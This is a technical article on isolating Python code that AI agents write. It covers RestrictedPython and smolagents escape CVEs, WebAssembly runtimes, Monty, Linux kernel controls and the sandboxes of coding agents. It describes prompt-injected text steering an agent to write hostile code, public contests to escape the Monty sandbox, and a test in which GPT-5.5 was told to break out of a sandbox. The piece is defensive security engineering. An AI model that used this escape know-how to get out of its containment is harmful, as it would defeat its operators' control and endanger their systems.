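```

The model would then write `print(sum(float(x) for x in read_column("amount")))`, which needs neither `csv` nor `open`. `read_column` still runs with the application's full rights, but it is short enough for a person to review. This approach suits tasks that the developer can foresee. An agent that analyses whatever data a user uploads would need so many tools that permitting a large package may be the only practical choice.

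### The record of escapes

Vulnerability databases give each publicly reported flaw a CVE number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. Most of the following entries come from GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a list of the package's known flaws. The earliest entry's score comes from OSV's *GHSA-wqc8-x2pr-7jqh* (2023).

| Flaw in RestrictedPython | What went wrong | Score | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
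| CVE-2023-37271 | Code could reach stack frames and then run without restrictions | 8.4 | 5.3 and 6.1 |
| CVE-2023-41039 | String formatting read attributes without going through the guards | 8.3 | 5.4 and 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | Error objects and the `string` module leaked protected information | None listed | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-22153 | A bug in CPython let code bypass the restrictions | 7.9 | 8.0 |
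| CVE-2026-55830 | A check on reserved names missed one case, so code could replace a guard | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-76825 | String formatting again avoided the guards, in applications that exposed the `string` module | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The formatting flaws result from RestrictedPython's design. Python's formatting functions use their own code to look up attributes, and RestrictedPython never rewrites that code. The developers fixed this in 2023, but a related bypass through the same module turned up three years later.

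CVE-2025-22153 affected RestrictedPython from version 6.0, which first allowed `except*`, a way of handling several errors at once. A bug in how CPython ran this syntax made an escape possible. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), RestrictedPython's developers thought CPython should fix the bug, and they removed support for the syntax until it did. A tool that leaves execution to CPython can only protect itself from the interpreter's bugs by blocking the code that triggers them.

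*CVE-2026-55830 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, classifies the flaw as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". Stinner made the same objection to audit events. RestrictedPython allows only the syntax on its list, but it protects the guards' names with a deny list of places where code might redefine them.

The best-known flaw in the smolagents executor is CVE-2025-5120. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, attackers could use permitted modules and functions to run any code they liked on the host. NVD names version 1.14.0 as affected and 1.17.0 as the fix, and gives no score of its own. Other databases disagree about both the severity and the affected versions:

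- OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) has a score of 7.6, from the CVE record assigned by the bug bounty platform huntr, and lists only version 1.14.0.
- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) has a score of 9.9, from the advisory database of the Python Packaging Authority, and lists every version before 1.17.0.

Both scores are based on the same damage to data and services. The lower one applies when the attack needs a user to do something and the damage stays within the flawed component. The higher one applies when neither is true. For an application that relied on the executor to protect its host, 9.9 seems closer, because the damage goes beyond the executor. The wider version range is also safer for a developer to follow.

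Hugging Face fixed another flaw in version 1.21.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes an incomplete check on Python's double-underscore attributes, which much introspection relies on. To exploit it, an attacker needs a prompt injection that makes the agent write the harmful code. The security company JFrog assigned the record, which has a severity score of 7.6.

That fix was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, published in March 2026, describes a remaining weakness in a development version of smolagents 1.25.0. The vulnerability database VulDB scored it 5.3 and reported that Hugging Face had not replied when contacted. Snyk, a security company, lists a code injection flaw in the executor for every version from 1.21.0 onwards and lists no fixed version. This may be the same weakness or a related one.

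n8n, a tool for automating workflows, has a similar history. Its users can put a piece of Python into a workflow, and n8n restricts that code from inside the interpreter. Databases recorded five escapes in the first half of 2026, all of which required an account on the n8n server:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), from January, involved string formatting and error handling. INCIBE scores it 8.5 and lists versions up to 2.4.2 as affected.
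- GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026), from February, affected servers on which an administrator had switched on Python and the task runner, the part of n8n that executes users' code.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* attributes an escape to built-in objects that n8n had not restricted enough. n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1.
- Corgea's *n8n has a Python Task Runner Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* gives a score of 7.5 and fixes in 1.123.32, 2.17.4 and 2.18.1.
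- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026), from June, has a score of 8.5 under the older scoring system and 7.1 under the newer one. The fixes are in 1.123.48, 2.21.8 and 2.22.4.

### What a count of advisories cannot show

The number of advisories is a poor basis for ranking these tools. Emptied builtins are the weakest of these restrictions, yet CPython has no advisory for escapes from them because its developers close such reports as "not a bug". A tool may also have no advisories because nobody has looked for flaws in it.

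Counts also depend on how people file and classify reports. CVE-2025-5120 has both a CVE entry and a PYSEC entry, so a count could include it twice, once under 2025 and once under 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a flaw in a web browsing tool that is unrelated to the executor. A count of CVEs could also miss "a potential breakout capability" that RestrictedPython's developers fixed in version 7.2, because their changelog gives no CVE number for it. huntr lists reports about smolagents with labels such as "informative", "not applicable" and "spam", so someone has to judge which reports become advisories.

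An advisory shows that hostile code could have escaped from particular versions, but not whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) lists affected versions of RestrictedPython from 4.0, released in May 2019, to 8.2, released in May 2026. The flaw puts these versions at level 1 at best on georgebuilds' scale, but there was no public record of it when a developer might have chosen version 8.2 in June 2026.

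### Cheap protection against accidents

Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools stop accidents with very little overhead, and that developers fix flaws as people report them. The first point is convincing. If the model imports a module it doesn't need or writes a loop that never ends, the smolagents executor returns an error that the model can use to correct its code. The application doesn't have to start a container or even a second process.

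RestrictedPython can also be a reasonable choice when you know who wrote the code. GitLab notes that CVE-2023-37271 endangered only Zope and Plone sites that let untrusted users write scripts, which is not the default and is probably extremely rare. Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* suggests possibly adding RestrictedPython to other protection when the untrusted code has a strictly defined job. The sales job fits that description quite well.

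Agents remove the condition that made the Plone sites fairly safe, because a model writes every script, and injected text may be steering that model. The 8.3 score for CVE-2026-55830 is based on an attacker with high privileges, such as someone the site allows to write scripts. An attacker who can put a sentence into `sales.csv` may need no privileges. Changing only that assumption raises the score to 9.6 under the standard formula.

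The argument that escapes can be patched is weaker. A patch protects only the applications that install it, and it can't undo the theft of a password during an earlier escape. A fix can also be incomplete, as happened with CVE-2025-9959. Hugging Face no longer presents its executor as a security sandbox, so developers can't assume that the company will treat every escape as urgent.

The n8n advisories show how to benefit from a restricted interpreter without relying on its restrictions to hold. n8n can run Python in an internal mode, on the same host as the main application, or in an external mode, in a separate container. According to INCIBE's record of the January flaw, an attacker could take over the whole n8n instance in internal mode. In external mode, the same escape led only into the separate container. NVD warns in its entry for CVE-2026-27494 that an attacker who escapes in external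 mode might still reach other tasks on the same runner. If several customers' sales jobs shared one runner, an escape from one job could expose the others' figures, so each job would need its own runner.

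## What changes when Python runs in a separate runtime without system access?

The restrictions described so far are meant to stop untrusted code from opening files and connections in an interpreter that can do both. A developer can instead start with an interpreter that has no access to the outside world and add only the access the job needs. Nick Coghlan's distinction between Python the language and CPython is compatible with this approach.

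For the sales job, the application has to supply a way to read `sales.csv` and a way to return the total. It doesn't need a complete list of forbidden operations.

### PyPy's sandbox

PyPy is an alternative implementation of Python. Its developers write the interpreter in a restricted form of Python, and a translation program turns it into C. According to the PyPy documentation, this program can also produce a sandboxed interpreter that replaces every call to an outside function with a message to another process.

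The application starts the sandboxed version as a child process and acts as its controller. A call to `open` goes through these steps:

1. The child process writes the name of the operation and its arguments to a pipe, then waits.
2. The controller reads the message and looks up the path in a directory tree of its own, which need not match the real disk.
3. If the controller allows the request, it opens the file itself and sends back an invented number to identify it.
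4. When the job reads from that number, the controller reads the file and sends back the contents.

The controller can also cap the child's memory and running time.

This protection depends on the generated C code. If an attacker used a memory bug to run native code in the child process, that code could make system calls directly. PyPy's developers think such an attack is unlikely to work. Because a program generates the C, they have fewer lines to get right than CPython's developers do, and the sandboxed version checks for out-of-bounds memory access as it runs.

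The design has held up better than the software, whose documentation now opens with a warning that it describes "the old, unmaintained version" and refers to a 2019 message for details of a replacement still in progress. Below the warning, the documentation still claims that "you get a fully secure version", just as Python's old chapter on restricted execution kept a confident claim below its own warning. The developers tested the sandbox with PyPy2, which runs Python 2, and most built-in modules are disabled. The sales job would fail there regardless, because `open` in Python 2 has no `newline` option.

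### CPython and MicroPython in WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose programs, called modules, run inside an engine such as wasmtime. A module's instructions can address only the memory that the engine gives it, and none of them can make a system call. To get anything from outside, the module has to call a function supplied by its host, the program running the engine.

CPython needs files even to start, so WebAssembly builds for use outside the browser rely on WASI, a standard set of functions for accessing files, clocks and similar services. The host decides which folders and environment variables these functions expose.

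Running CPython in WebAssembly solves a problem that defeated pysandbox, which depended on all of CPython's C code being free of exploitable bugs. In WebAssembly, a memory bug in that code can damage only the module's own memory. An attacker who took over the whole interpreter could still call only the functions the host supplied.

Pydantic, which makes the Monty sandbox described below, includes tests of CPython 3.14.7 in wasmtime in its *Comparison to Alternatives*. In that build, trying to create a socket or start a program or thread raises an error, and `ctypes` can't be imported. The sales job should run almost unchanged, since `csv` is in the standard library. Packages written entirely in Python also work, but packages that contain C code need to be compiled for WASI. The developer has to assemble the pieces, including the WebAssembly module and a folder with the standard library.

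MicroPython, which targets small devices, is much lighter. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Simon Willison (2026) describes an alpha package he released that June. He develops the open-source data tool Datasette and wanted a sandbox that people could install along with his Python packages. His WebAssembly file is only 362 KB. MicroPython has a small part of Python's standard library, so a model writing the sales job would probably have to split each line of the file into columns without `csv`.

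wasmtime can limit a module's memory directly. It limits computation with "fuel", which runs down as the module executes operations, so an endless loop eventually stops. Fuel doesn't convert neatly into seconds. Willison set a default of 20 million units but was not confident that this was the right value.

AI models wrote much of the package, including 78 lines of C that let sandboxed code call functions in the host. Willison, who says he is no C programmer, could accept the risk of a flaw in the C because at worst the module would stop with an error. This is a good argument about the host's memory, but it doesn't cover the functions the host supplies. Code that took over the module could call any of them with any arguments, so each function has to check the calls it receives.

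### Pyodide and its JavaScript host

Pyodide, the WebAssembly build of CPython that smolagents supports, runs inside a JavaScript host, usually a browser. Its main attraction is its range of packages, including compiled ones such as NumPy and pandas. In *16 posts tagged “python” and “sandboxing”*, Willison welcomed the 2026 release of Pyodide 314.0 because package authors could now publish WebAssembly builds on PyPI, Python's public package index.

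Pyodide also gives Python code a bridge for running any JavaScript, so the code can reach whatever the JavaScript host can reach. The WebAssembly boundary still protects the host's memory, but Python code can send requests across that boundary through the bridge.

In a web page, the browser keeps JavaScript away from the user's files, although the code may still reach data that belongs to the page. On a server, a JavaScript program in Node.js can normally read files and start other programs. Deno, another JavaScript runtime, blocks such access unless the person who starts it grants permission. What Pyodide can access on a server therefore depends on those permissions. Pydantic rates Pyodide's security as poor for this use and says memory limits are hard to enforce in Deno.

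Pydantic had tried this combination in mcp-run-python, a server that ran Python for agents. In the package description, *MCP Run Python*, Pydantic promised that running Pyodide in Deno isolated the code from the operating system. But the start-up command that Willison quoted from the project in April 2025 gave Deno unrestricted network access. If the sales job had run there, code that used the JavaScript bridge could have bypassed the ban on connections.

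Pydantic archived the project on 30 January 2026, saying it had found no safe way to run Python in Pyodide with reasonable latency. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2628* (2026), a July advisory, warns that untrusted code could take over the server, that every version is affected and that no patch is available. Developers can still use Pyodide itself, but they need to know exactly what its JavaScript host can reach.

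### Monty

Pydantic replaced mcp-run-python with Monty, a new interpreter for a subset of Python. Monty is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and runs programs itself instead of passing them to CPython, according to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*.

Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that Monty has no operations that access the host, except for reading the clock and getting random numbers. When untrusted code tries to open a file, Monty pauses and sends the host a description of the request. If the host allows the request, it carries it out and Monty resumes with the result. This is close to PyPy's design. Monty also runs each session in a separate worker process that starts with no environment variables, so the database password is not in the worker's memory.

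Monty leaves out a lot of Python. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists `csv`, `json`, `decimal` and `statistics` among the available modules, though most cover only part of what CPython offers. Programs can't import third-party packages, define their own exception classes or use `del`. Stinner complained about the loss of `del` in pysandbox. Such gaps matter less when a model writes the code, because the model can read the error message and try something else. In a Hacker News discussion started by theanonymousone, Willison said that models can easily work around Monty's gaps but that much existing Python code won't run.

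Pydantic's *Resource Limits* describes how Monty can limit memory, execution time and the depth of nested function calls. The memory and time limits are off until the developer sets them. If a program tries to create a trillion-character string under a memory limit, Monty blocks the operation before allocating any memory for it. Monty doesn't count all the memory that the worker process uses, so Pydantic also recommends setting an operating system limit. In *pydantic-monty investigation* (May 2026), Willison had Claude Code examine the limits, and they appeared to work as advertised.

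In August 2026 Pydantic still called its Monty interpreter experimental and "not ready for prime time". On 24 November it released version 1.7.0 with the label "Production/Stable" (Pydantic, 2026). The label is Pydantic's own, and three months is a short time for a new interpreter to prove reliable.

| Runtime | Status in late 2026 | Libraries | Time to start a new sandbox | Resource limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
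| PyPy's sandbox | Old version unmaintained, replacement unfinished | Few built-in modules | Not tested | Memory, elapsed time |
| CPython in wasmtime | Works with CPython 3.14.7, but the developer assembles it | Most of the standard library, pure Python packages | 16 ms | Memory, fuel |
| MicroPython in wasmtime | Alpha | Small part of the standard library | Not tested | Memory, fuel |
| Pyodide in Deno | Pyodide maintained, mcp-run-python archived | Almost all, including many compiled packages | 2,700 ms | Memory hard to limit |
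| Monty | Labelled stable | Part of the standard library, no third-party packages | 0.8 ms | Memory, time, call depth, requests to the host |

Pydantic, which has an interest in the result, reported these times, mostly from tests on one Apple computer in September 2026. The Monty figure applies when a worker is already waiting. Starting a new one takes about 5 ms. The CPython figure applies when the developer has compiled the module for the machine in advance. Compiling it on the spot raises the time to about 340 ms. Pydantic tested an older release of Pyodide through mcp-run-python, so Pyodide 314.0 may perform differently.

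For the sales job, the difference between 0.8 and 16 ms hardly matters, because the model probably takes seconds to write the program. An extra 2.7 seconds might annoy a user waiting for an answer.

### The sales job on Monty

The application below gives Monty one read-only folder, which contains only `sales.csv`. The untrusted code accesses the folder as `/data`, so the application has to tell the model that the file is at `/data/sales.csv`.

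```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty, MountDir

limits = {"max_memory": 256_000_000,
          "max_feed_duration_secs": 5,
          "max_total_sleep_secs": 1}

with MountDir(host_path="/srv/sales-job", virtual_path="/data",
              mode="read-only") as folder:
    with Monty(execution_clock="cpu", request_timeout=10) as pool:
        with pool.checkout(limits=limits) as session:
            session.feed_run(generated_code, mount=folder)
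```

With the new path, the program from the first section should print the right total if Monty's partial `csv` module supports the features the program uses. The program may need more memory than in CPython because Monty turns this kind of expression into a full list first, while CPython adds up the amounts as it reads them.

If the model's code tries to open a file outside `/data`, the request fails because the host has supplied only that directory. Importing `socket` or `subprocess` fails because Monty has neither module. If the code tries to read an environment variable, the request goes to the host, which has no function to handle it. Exceeding the memory or time limit raises an error that the code can't catch, unlike the exceptions from an audit hook. The application should then discard the session, because Pydantic does not guarantee that the session's memory is still in a valid state.

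By default, Monty counts elapsed time while the interpreter is running. The `execution_clock` setting makes it count processor time, which the 5-second limit requires, but works only on Linux. The `request_timeout` setting kills a worker that hangs for 10 seconds, but local workers have no such deadline by default.

Time spent sleeping doesn't count towards either of the first two limits. Monty cuts each sleep to 10 seconds and allows a session 1,000 requests to the host by default, so a program that only slept could last almost three hours. The third limit in the example stops it after a total of one second.

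### If the job needs pandas

Models often use pandas, a package for working with tables, even when a task doesn't require it. In Monty, `import pandas` raises an error. The agent can return the error to the model, which can then use `csv` instead. This works for adding up a column, but matching records from several files by date without pandas requires longer code that is more likely to contain mistakes. Sandboxes don't check whether the answer is correct.

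The application could run pandas itself and give Monty a single function, such as one that returns monthly totals. Exposing all of pandas this way would be unsafe, because functions supplied by the host run in the application's process with its rights, and pandas can read files, fetch URLs and load pickles, which can run code when loaded.

Changing the runtime helps only in some cases. To run pandas on CPython in wasmtime, a developer would need WASI builds of pandas and its compiled dependencies. Pyodide already runs pandas, but the developer has to confine the JavaScript host. Pydantic also sells a server version of Monty that can pass a session to full CPython. Pydantic warns that none of Monty's guarantees apply to that session, and that the session's safety depends on the container or virtual machine around it.

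### The functions that the host supplies

The functions an application gives to untrusted code are probably the weakest point in any of these designs. Pydantic guarantees that the code can reach only what the developer supplied, but "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe".

Suppose the sales figures were in the database instead of a file. The application might offer a function `run_query(sql)` that runs any database command. Hostile code would never receive the password, but it could read or delete everything the password gives access to. A function `sales_total(month)` that accepts only a valid month would be much safer. Limiting what each operation can do is also safer for PyPy's controller and for the functions a WebAssembly host supplies.

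These functions also run outside the sandbox's resource limits. If a function accepts a number of rows and builds a list of that length, a tiny program can make the application run out of memory. Monty's clock stops while the host runs them, so a slow function needs its own timeout.

Monty is stricter than Python's old `Bastion` module about objects that the application shares, because it allows no methods until the developer lists them. If a permitted method returns another object, Monty blocks that object unless the developer has set rules for it too. An application could share an account object without exposing the database connection behind it.

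### Flaws in the runtime itself

The runtime's own code still has to be correct. A bug in wasmtime could let a module reach the host's memory, and a bug in Monty could expose the memory of its worker process. Willison prefers WebAssembly partly because browsers have tested it against hostile code for nearly a decade. That testing supports the format's design, but wasmtime is a different engine from the ones browsers use. In the Hacker News discussion, he was a little nervous about Monty because a new implementation leaves plenty of room for security bugs in unusual cases.

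A public contest had already uncovered one such bug. In April 2026 Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a server protected only by Monty. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs ran his own code on the server and obtained the secret in less than 48 hours. He used a memory bug involving one of the few parts of Monty where the programmers had switched off some of Rust's safety checks. Pydantic fixed the bug and reviewed the other parts where checks were switched off.

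A second round began at the end of May with a $10,000 prize. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped, although participants reported crashes and gaps in the resource limits. This is encouraging, but the round could not test the many Python features Monty has gained since then.

Willison ran a much smaller test of his MicroPython sandbox. He put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 inside it at high reasoning effort and challenged the model to break out. By 6 June it had not succeeded. This makes it less likely that the sandbox has an obvious hole that a capable model would find when told to look.

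GPT-5.5's failure to find a flaw in the sandbox is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. Willison doesn't report how many attempts the model made or how long it worked, and he had no comparison, such as a copy of the sandbox with a known flaw, to show whether the model could have found one. By comparison, Monty's first contest drew about 1.5 million requests from roughly 650 internet addresses, and only one participant obtained the secret. Willison does not recommend the package to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

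The damage from an escape depends on where the runtime runs. Pydantic tested wasmtime inside the application's own process, where a successful attacker could read the database password from memory. An attacker who escapes from Monty reaches a worker process that doesn't hold the password, but Pydantic notes that the worker has the same operating system rights as the application. The attacker could therefore read the password if it were in a configuration file. A compromised worker might also expose later jobs, because Monty reuses each local worker for up to 1,000 sessions by default.

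Developers can reduce this risk by putting one runtime inside another. *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, February 2026) describes getting Monty to work as a WebAssembly module, which Willison calls "a sandbox-in-a-sandbox". A memory bug like the one in the April contest would then damage only the module's memory. The attacker would need a second flaw, in the engine or in a function the host supplies, to reach the application.

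## What can the operating system enforce without Docker?

Developers who find Python's own restrictions too weak often turn to Docker, the best-known program for building and running containers. On Linux, Docker gets its isolation from the kernel, and other programs can use the kernel to impose many of the same limits. An application can start an ordinary CPython process and have the kernel confine it without a container engine, so a sandbox can be lightweight without relying on restrictions inside the Python process.

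### Limits that the standard library can request

Python's standard library is enough for a first version. Its `subprocess` module starts a separate process, and its `resource` module gives access to `setrlimit`, a system call that caps what a process may use. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a programmer's account of a sandbox for a side project, describes how to combine them. The new process starts with normal rights, lowers its own limits and only then passes the untrusted code to `exec`. The program below runs the sales job this way on Linux:

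```python
import subprocess
import sys
import tempfile

launcher = """
import resource, sys
generated_code = sys.stdin.read()
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (256_000_000, 256_000_000))
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (5, 5))
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_FSIZE, (64_000, 64_000))
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_NPROC, (1, 1))
exec(generated_code, {"__name__": "__main__"})
"""
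command = [sys.executable, "-I", "-c", launcher]

with tempfile.TemporaryFile("w+") as output:
    subprocess.run(command, input=generated_code, text=True,
                   stdout=output, stderr=subprocess.STDOUT,
                   cwd="/srv/sales-job", env={}, timeout=10,
                   user="sales-job", group="sales-job", extra_groups=[])
    output.seek(0)
    answer = output.read()
```

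Setting `env={}` starts the child without environment variables, so it doesn't inherit the database password. By default, `subprocess` also closes files and connections that the child would otherwise inherit, such as the application's database connection.

The child runs under its own user account, `sales-job`, because a Linux process can normally read the environment that another process of the same user started with. Under the application's account, the child could read the password there, even though its own environment is clean. The program also changes the child's groups, because otherwise the child would keep the application's group memberships and could read files shared with those groups.

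The four `setrlimit` calls cap memory at 256 MB, processor time at 5 seconds and each written file at 64 KB, and stop the job from creating further processes. The `timeout` setting kills a job that is still running after 10 seconds, including one that only sleeps.

The output goes to a temporary file because the kernel applies the file size limit only to regular files. If the application collected the output through a pipe instead, a program that printed forever could fill the application's memory. *Running Untrusted Python Code* uses the same limit against endless output.

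These limits hold because the kernel stores and checks them. Each has a current value and a ceiling, and an ordinary process can lower its ceiling but can't raise it. Hostile code may use introspection, load native code or take over the whole interpreter, but it can't raise the ceilings. When the 5 seconds run out, the kernel kills the process without waiting for Python to handle a signal, so a long calculation in C can't delay the kill the way one delayed pysandbox's timeout.

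Several gaps remain. The job can replace itself with another program, although that program keeps the same limits. The memory cap counts the address space a process reserves, which can be much more than it uses, so some numerical libraries fail under a cap that should be ample. The file size cap applies to each file separately, so a job could fill the disk with many small files in any folder it can write to. Switching to another account requires administrator rights, which an application shouldn't have, so a small separate service may have to launch the jobs.

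The largest gaps are in file and network access. The `sales-job` account can read every file readable by all users of the machine, which may include configuration files containing passwords. The program above also does not stop the job from opening a network connection. Linux has three further features that can close these gaps.

### Kernel namespaces

A kernel namespace changes what a process can see. Linux has several kinds, and four of them matter here:

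- A mount namespace gives the process its own directory tree. A file outside that tree has no path, so the process can't open it.
- A process namespace hides all processes outside it. The sales job could not find the application, let alone read its environment.
- A network namespace has its own network devices. A new one contains only a loopback device, through which programs inside it can reach each other.
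- A user namespace has its own numbering of user accounts. An ordinary user can be the administrator inside it without gaining any rights outside.

Creating the first three normally requires administrator rights. A program without those rights can first create a user namespace, become administrator inside it, and then create those three.

The launcher sets all this up before the untrusted code starts. A new mount namespace begins as a copy of the old one, so the launcher must build a smaller directory tree. It must also close any file or connection that the job shouldn't use, because anything already open keeps working. It then drops its administrator rights inside the user namespace. After that, the untrusted code can't get back to the original view of the system unless the launcher left a way to do so or the kernel has a flaw.

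For the sales job, this makes the ban on connections a level 4 limit on georgebuilds' scale, because the job has no network device that connects to anything outside it.

### Seccomp filters

Seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make. In its original mode, a process can only read and write files that are already open, exit, and return from a signal handler. In filter mode, the developer chooses which calls to allow and what happens when the process attempts any other call. The filter in *Running Untrusted Python Code* returns the error "operation not permitted" so that users can tell they have hit a restriction. An agent's model could use the same message to correct its code.

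The kernel runs the filter on every system call, but the filter gets only the call's number and its numeric arguments. When a program opens a file, the argument is the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the name stored there. It therefore can't allow `sales.csv` while refusing other files, though it can allow writing to standard output, which is always file number 1. A launcher that used a strict filter would have to import `csv` and open the sales file before turning the filter on, and the filter would have to allow reading from that open file.

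A process usually installs the filter on itself just before it runs the untrusted code. An ordinary process must first give up the ability to gain extra rights from programs it starts. Once the filter is installed, neither the process nor its children can remove it. They can only add further restrictions, and only if the existing filter allows that.

A good filter is hard to write because CPython makes many system calls that don't correspond to anything in the program, such as calls to get more memory. An update to Python or the system's C library can introduce different calls, so a filter that worked before the update may break a correct sales job.

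### Landlock file rules

Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, can distinguish between files, which seccomp can't. A process gives the kernel a list of files or folders and the operations it may perform on each. The kernel then refuses those kinds of operation everywhere else. For the sales job, the rules would allow reading in Python's library folders and in `/srv/sales-job`, and no writing anywhere. Later kernels added rules for TCP ports.

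A process applies Landlock rules to itself, and any program it starts inherits them. The process can add restrictions later but can't remove any, and files it opened before applying the rules stay usable. Landlock needs neither administrator rights nor a user namespace. Its rules don't cover every file operation, so the process might still learn that a forbidden file exists and how large it is.

*Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that combines Landlock with seccomp to confine agents' code without administrator rights. In a preliminary test on a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a program's start-up time, while Docker was roughly 44 times slower. But Sandlock raised the median time for two confined programs to exchange a short message and reply from 20 to 55 microseconds, whereas Docker added nothing. Start-up time matters more for a short job like this one, which exchanges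 no messages while it runs.

### Combining the limits with bubblewrap

A developer doesn't have to make the system calls for kernel namespaces by hand. Bubblewrap is a small program, run with the command `bwrap`, that creates them and builds the directory tree from its command-line options. To use it for the sales job, the application can keep the earlier program, replace `command` and drop the settings `cwd`, `user`, `group` and `extra_groups`:

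```python
command = [
    "/usr/bin/bwrap", "--unshare-all", "--new-session", "--die-with-parent",
    "--ro-bind", "/usr", "/usr",
    "--symlink", "usr/lib", "/lib",
    "--symlink", "usr/lib64", "/lib64",
    "--ro-bind", "/srv/sales-job", "/data",
    "--remount-ro", "/",
    "--chdir", "/data",
    "/usr/bin/python3", "-I", "-c", launcher,
]
```

The option `--unshare-all` creates a new kernel namespace of every kind that bubblewrap supports. The next lines add `/usr` and the job's own folder from the real disk to the new tree, both read-only. On most current Linux systems, `/usr` contains Python and its library, so `import csv` works without the advance import that the audit hook required. The job starts in its own folder, so `open("sales.csv")` works unchanged.

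The rest of the tree exists only in memory. The option `--remount-ro` makes it read-only. Otherwise, the job could fill it with files, and the memory they used would not count toward the 256 MB limit. The limits in `launcher` still apply. The job no longer needs a separate account to keep it away from the application's files and processes, so the application can launch it without administrator rights.

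This arrangement enforces the sales job's limits on files, the password, the network, memory and processor time. The job still can't create a new process. It could replace itself with a program from `/usr`, but that program would have the same restrictions. The example has no seccomp filter, although bubblewrap can install one that the developer supplies.

*sandbubble* (Stowers, 2026) is a more convenient version of the same idea for code written by agents. Developers copy a single Python file into their project, and it runs code in a bubblewrap sandbox with read-only system folders, private temporary folders and one writable folder for passing data in and out. The sandbox also includes a virtual environment, so the code can use the project's packages.

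sandbubble adds AppArmor, a Linux security feature that applies an administrator's rules to particular programs. It writes the rules for the project's virtual environment, and once an administrator has installed them, it runs a set of checks to confirm that the isolation works. These checks are valuable because a sandbox with a mistake in its settings usually runs ordinary programs perfectly well.

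The defaults in sandbubble don't suit the sales job. It leaves the network on, which Stowers calls "a convenience choice, not a safety one", and the developer has to add limits on memory and processor time. Stowers recommends it for a company's internal agents but not for hostile input from the public.

Some agent libraries let the developer choose between a container and an ordinary process. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for agents that use small language models, which can execute code in Docker, a subprocess or a microVM run by Firecracker. In general, a subprocess has only the limits that somebody sets on it. The Linux command `unshare` can start a subprocess in new kernel namespaces, including one that cuts off the network, but this hides no files until somebody changes the subprocess's copy of the directory tree. A developer who runs an agent's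 code in a subprocess should therefore check which files the code can read.

### macOS and Windows

The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which is built into the system. `sandbox-exec` runs a command under a profile, a text file of rules for files, the network and other resources. The kernel enforces those rules on the command and every process it starts. A profile for the sales job could deny everything by default, then allow reading in Python's folders and the job's folder. Apple has long marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated, but the makers of coding agents still depend on it.

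Windows has isolation features too, but none that fits an agent as well. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why OpenAI rejected three of them:

- AppContainer gives strong isolation to apps that know in advance what they need, but a coding agent may run almost any tool.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop. Codex needs to work on the user's actual files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include the feature.
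- Integrity labels stop a process with a low trust level from writing to files with a higher one. To let Codex write to a project, OpenAI would have had to give the project the low label, which would have let every other low-trust process write there as well.

OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex instead. In the first version, Windows refused writes outside the folders that Codex had approved, but only environment variables and similar settings kept programs off the network, and a program could ignore these and open a connection directly. OpenAI wanted to block connections with the Windows firewall, but the firewall couldn't single out commands that ran under the user's own account. The current version therefore creates two extra accounts, one of which has no network access, and needs administrator rights to set them up.

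According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the Windows sandbox for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, does put the low label on files and folders it needs to write to, and the label stays after the session ends. Wiesen's objection applies to this design, although the design avoids the extra accounts.

The sales job's launcher would not run on Windows at all, because Python has no `resource` module there.

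### The local sandboxes of coding agents

Three widely used coding agents run commands on the user's machine under limits of this kind, but they differ considerably in their defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | No, for the sandbox around the whole program |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Containers or bubblewrap |
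| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt or containers |
| Windows, without a Linux layer | None | Extra accounts, restricted rights, firewall rules | Integrity labels |
| Files that commands can read | Almost the whole disk | Almost the whole disk | Most files, in the default macOS profile |
| Network | Approved hosts only, through a proxy | Off | Open, in the default macOS profile |

Gemini CLI's Linux entry combines two sources. Google's guide describes only containers on Linux, while *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also found support for bubblewrap. The study lists no sandbox for another agent, Mistral Vibe.

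Anthropic chose operating system limits for Claude Code because they also cover any script or program that a command starts. On Linux, each command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. A relay passes the command's traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each hostname against a list. Programs that don't use the proxy can't connect, and Anthropic notes that these include most database drivers. The proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so hostile code may be able to reach other hosts by misstating where it is connecting.

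Claude Code can also let a command use a secret, such as an access key, without revealing it to the command. The command gets a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key into requests to approved hosts. This protects the key from theft, but hostile code could still misuse it by making its own requests to those hosts.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run outside it under separate permission rules. To isolate the whole agent, a user can start it inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap isolation to any process. A developer could run the sales job in it too.

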